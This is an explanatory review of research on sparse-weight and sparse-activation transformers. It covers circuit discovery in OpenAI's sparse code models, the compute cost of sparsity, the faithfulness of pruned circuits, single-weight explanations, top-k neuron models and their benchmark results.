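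Suppose the first neuron is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other tokens, and the head multiplies it by 8 to get the relevance scores. The softmax then gives the opening quote e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or about 99.3% of the attention. If the second neuron is +1 at the opening quote, the last token receives about +0.99. For a single quote, the second neuron would be −1 and the last token would receive about −0.99.

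The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that a person could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also tested their simplifying assumption that the last token's query is always the same. Fixing the query on all the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. However, some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

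### Twenty tasks in Python

The researchers wrote 20 tasks of this kind, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly. In another, it has to predict "in" after the start of a "for" loop and a colon after the start of a "while" loop.

For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from a model badly damaged performance on the task.

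The researchers then explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the others are probably harder to explain. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

A reader can predict a weakness of this method from the circuit. After 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also caused the model to close a simple list with two brackets.

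The explanation of the bracket circuit predicted new errors in the complete model, which is much better evidence than a small circuit alone. But the bracket circuit is more connected to the rest of the model than the quote circuit is. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of the explanation have another 1,217. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

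### Bridges to dense models

Since people will mostly use dense models, the OpenAI researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward part to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Training rewarded accurate translations and predicting the same tokens as the dense model when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

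In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote. They found the sparse model's channel for quote type, calculated the change that would make the channel represent a single quote, and used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

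Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary. A bridged sparse model is also a post-hoc explanation, because the dense model computes its normal answers without it.

### Why sparse weights are expensive

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered non-zero weights don't fill the blocks, so a program that skips the zeros has to use the slower units. It must then skip about 94% of the arithmetic just to match the speed of the faster units, and it also loses time finding the non-zero weights. The researchers found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights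 were non-zero.

They doubt that better chips could close the gap. A chip for scattered weights must be able to send any number to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a chip for dense weights can use for more arithmetic. Some existing chips can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

Zeroed weights currently save no computation or memory during training, because any of them might become non-zero again and the program computes and stores an adjustment for every one. If 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero, a model with 10 million non-zero weights would need about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 10 billion weights. Many neurons also die during training, which wastes the computation spent on them, even though the program leaves each neuron at least four connections to prevent this.

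Inactive neurons are easier to exploit than scattered weights. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2 billion weights with a mild L1 penalty on neuron activity, which left over 99% of neurons inactive on a typical token. Each feed-forward part had three weight matrices. The program needs all of the first to determine which neurons are active, but it can skip most of the other two. New software that packs the non-zero values together as the chip computes them made the largest model 20.5% faster at reading text and 21.9% faster to train. The gain is modest given how few neurons were active, but earlier sparse programs often ran slower than dense ones.

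The OpenAI researchers conclude that training the most capable models with sparse weights will be infeasible. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. Even that goal is still distant, because they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In November 2026, a year after the paper, Barez and colleagues still described this as an open challenge.

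### Why training starts dense

Training would take less compute if the model could be sparse from the start, but sparse networks trained this way tend to get stuck at poor solutions. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues studied this with an image classifier in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a dense network and gradually removed 80% of its connections, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they trained a network with only the remaining connections from the beginning, it ended up clearly worse than the pruned one.

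Evci and colleagues found that the loss decreased all the way along a straight line from the sparse network's starting weights to a good solution, but most of the line was nearly flat and gradient descent did not follow it. Once the network had settled on a poor solution, they could find no path to the good one along which the loss kept falling. When they allowed the missing connections to become non-zero along the way, they consistently found a path with much lower loss.

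For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the second must stay at zero. The loss is 2 when the first weight is −1, 5 when it is 0, and 1 when it is +1. Gradient descent that reaches −1 stays there, because the first weight would have to pass through 0, where the loss is 5, to reach +1. If the second weight could temporarily rise to 1, the loss halfway might be only 1.5, and gradient descent could reach +1 by that route.

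OpenAI's gradual schedule allows this freedom early in training, and the researchers found that it helped substantially. Evci and colleagues didn't find a path, but one may still exist. Their networks also had a fixed pattern of connections, whereas OpenAI's program can change the pattern at every step, which should make getting stuck less likely but probably doesn't rule it out.

### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

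A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. In 2026, a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on short, simple stories. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" for a named person, choose between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

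The same researcher then tested the pruning program on a task the model had never learned, which was to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, so a search may well find one that gives the desired output, whatever the full model does.

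Pruned circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to all tokens, but in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because the surviving nodes were active only on names. Other nodes represented different things after pruning. For example, one node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

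The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods work if the two people differ in gender, as they did in all the sentences used for pruning. The full model also chose correctly 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found a circuit that was nearly always wrong on same-gender pairs.

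Unlike the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Its author later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, but with averages, even the task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. The author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion against sparse training. The 16-fold figure also depends on pruning, so someone would have to measure it again with a better method.

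Barez and colleagues say OpenAI's removal tests confirm that the circuits are necessary and sufficient. Given the results of the nonsense task, sufficiency looks like weak evidence. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, tests single weights in the feed-forward layers, which avoids pruning. The researchers removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and showed them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to predict where the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function returned true at the words "import" and "from".

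To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the function is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only where the function is true gives 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. The researchers also tested keeping the weight only where the function was false. If this gives 2.3409, the recovery is 0.1. The final score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A weight counted as explained if it scored at least 0.75 with a function that was true for no more than half of the tokens.

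The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The story models come from the replication, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model. To count in the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
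| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Under the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times the other's share of explained weights. Using a different language model to write the functions changed some pass rates by as much as 30 points but never changed the order of the four models, so the exact percentages are less certain than the ranking.

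An explanation of this kind describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. The functions were also simple. They mostly checked one token or its neighbour, and none could express "inside an open string", the condition the quote circuit depends on. Some of the 85% of weights without a reliable explanation in OpenAI's model may therefore have a simple role that the functions couldn't describe.

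### Few active neurons

A model can also be sparse in its activity instead of its connections. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied a top-k rule to the output vector of every layer except the last two. The rule kept the 64 largest of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and set the rest to zero. As in OpenAI's models, the sparsity increased gradually, here over the first fifth of training.

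Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each dimension's activity was spread over the vocabulary. In the early layers, the spread was equivalent to an even distribution over about 12,000 tokens in a dense model and roughly 700 with top-k. The top-k dimensions had clearly specialised, and increasing one for "work" made the model write about work. But a dimension that responds to few tokens can still respond to unrelated ones, so this measure doesn't show how many dimensions a person could name.

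Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested that more directly in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026). They applied top-k only to the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, of which at most 8 are active on any token. GPT-4o-mini described a neuron based on the passages that most activated it, then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 other passages, half of which activated it. The scores below are averages over 100 random neurons per model.

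| | Neurons per layer | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons. One neuron responds to loud noises, another to verbs of planning, and a third to the moral at the end of a story. The test favoured passages that activate a neuron strongly, so it may miss weak responses to unrelated text, like those that troubled the SoLU researchers.

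For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when all the other neurons are set to zero. For 14 of 15 other prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons also kept 95%, and the median size was 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and the method selects neurons by zeroing the others, as the replication's pruning did. Removing the 11 neurons leaves "eat" with a fifth of its probability, so other neurons can partly replace them.

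These circuits don't explain the attention heads. Barez and colleagues describe recent work on fine-tuning language models with an L0 penalty on attention, which makes each head attend to only a few tokens while keeping performance close to the original. Sparse attention still has the earlier problem that the vector at one token can contain information from many others.

Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to test sparse autoencoders. The output of one of its feed-forward layers is a sum of a few known vectors, which an autoencoder should recover. They gave the autoencoder the right number of directions and the right number of active ones, but the average overlap between a true vector and the closest direction it found was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The model is small, but the result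 supports the concern that an autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well without finding the parts the network used to make it.

### The price in width

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their model to find out how sparsity affects the loss. M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, the length of a token's vector, and K is the number of neurons that may be active. This formula fitted the results well:

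loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

For the main model, with an M of 32 and a K of 8, it gives 1.44, and the actual loss was 1.466.

Both exponents are small, so neither number affects the loss much. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this 3% increase, M^0.038 must also rise by a factor of 8^0.015. M itself must therefore rise by

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.39 ≈ 2.3

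A model with 8 active neurons should therefore match one with 64 if its layers are 2.3 times as wide. The factor could be from about 1.9 to 3 at the extremes of the reported uncertainty in the two exponents.

The 2.3 figure understates the compute that sparsity required, because it compares two sparse models. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had layers only one-eighth as wide. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models widen their layers by 8 to 64 times without a matching rise in compute, but those models skip whole blocks of neurons, whereas a top-k rule has to compute every neuron's value before it can pick the largest.

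Very wide, very sparse layers also have more dead neurons. With 8 active neurons, 3.5% were dead in the main model and 22.9% in one twice as wide, although the program reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. The formula covers only five-layer models trained on children's stories, and it has no lower limit, so it wrongly implies that a wide enough layer would bring the loss to zero. It can't predict how much sparsity would worsen a large language model's performance.

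### Tests of commonsense and inference

Only two of these projects tested their models on commonsense questions. The table shows the results of Takahashi and colleagues' largest models, which had 24 layers. All figures are percentages.

| | Guessing | Dense | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| School science, easy (ARC-Easy) | about 25 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
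| School science, hard (ARC-Challenge) | about 25 | 29.5 | 21.4 |

On the easy science questions, the top-k model scored 31 points below the dense model, losing about four-fifths of the dense model's lead over guessing. On HellaSwag it lost about three-quarters of that lead. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences as just a few points. The differences on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA were small, but they mean little because even the dense model was hardly better than guessing on those tests.

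Cetin and colleagues had much better results. Their model with 1.5 billion weights used an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer. It averaged 46.2% on seven sets of questions, including CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, compared with 46.4% for the same model trained without the sparsity penalty. A model with a more common activation function, which rarely outputs exact zeros, scored 47.1%. At 2 billion weights, the model trained with the penalty scored 48.8% and the one trained without it scored 49.1%.

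The position of the zeros probably explains much of the contrast. In Takahashi and colleagues' model, all the information passed from one layer to the next has to fit into 64 numbers. Cetin and colleagues restricted only the neurons inside each layer and left the vector between layers dense. Their result suggests that a language model can leave nearly all its neurons inactive on any given token with almost no loss of accuracy. But they wanted faster models and didn't test whether people could interpret the neurons that remained active. Korznikov and colleagues, who did test that, acknowledge that a model of their size can't represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

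None of the papers reports a score on SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI. OpenAI's sparse models were trained only on Python, and the models from the replication and from Korznikov and colleagues were trained only on simple stories. The closest task to natural language inference was choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, which requires working out which person the pronoun refers to. On that task, the pruned model often used a method that the full model didn't.
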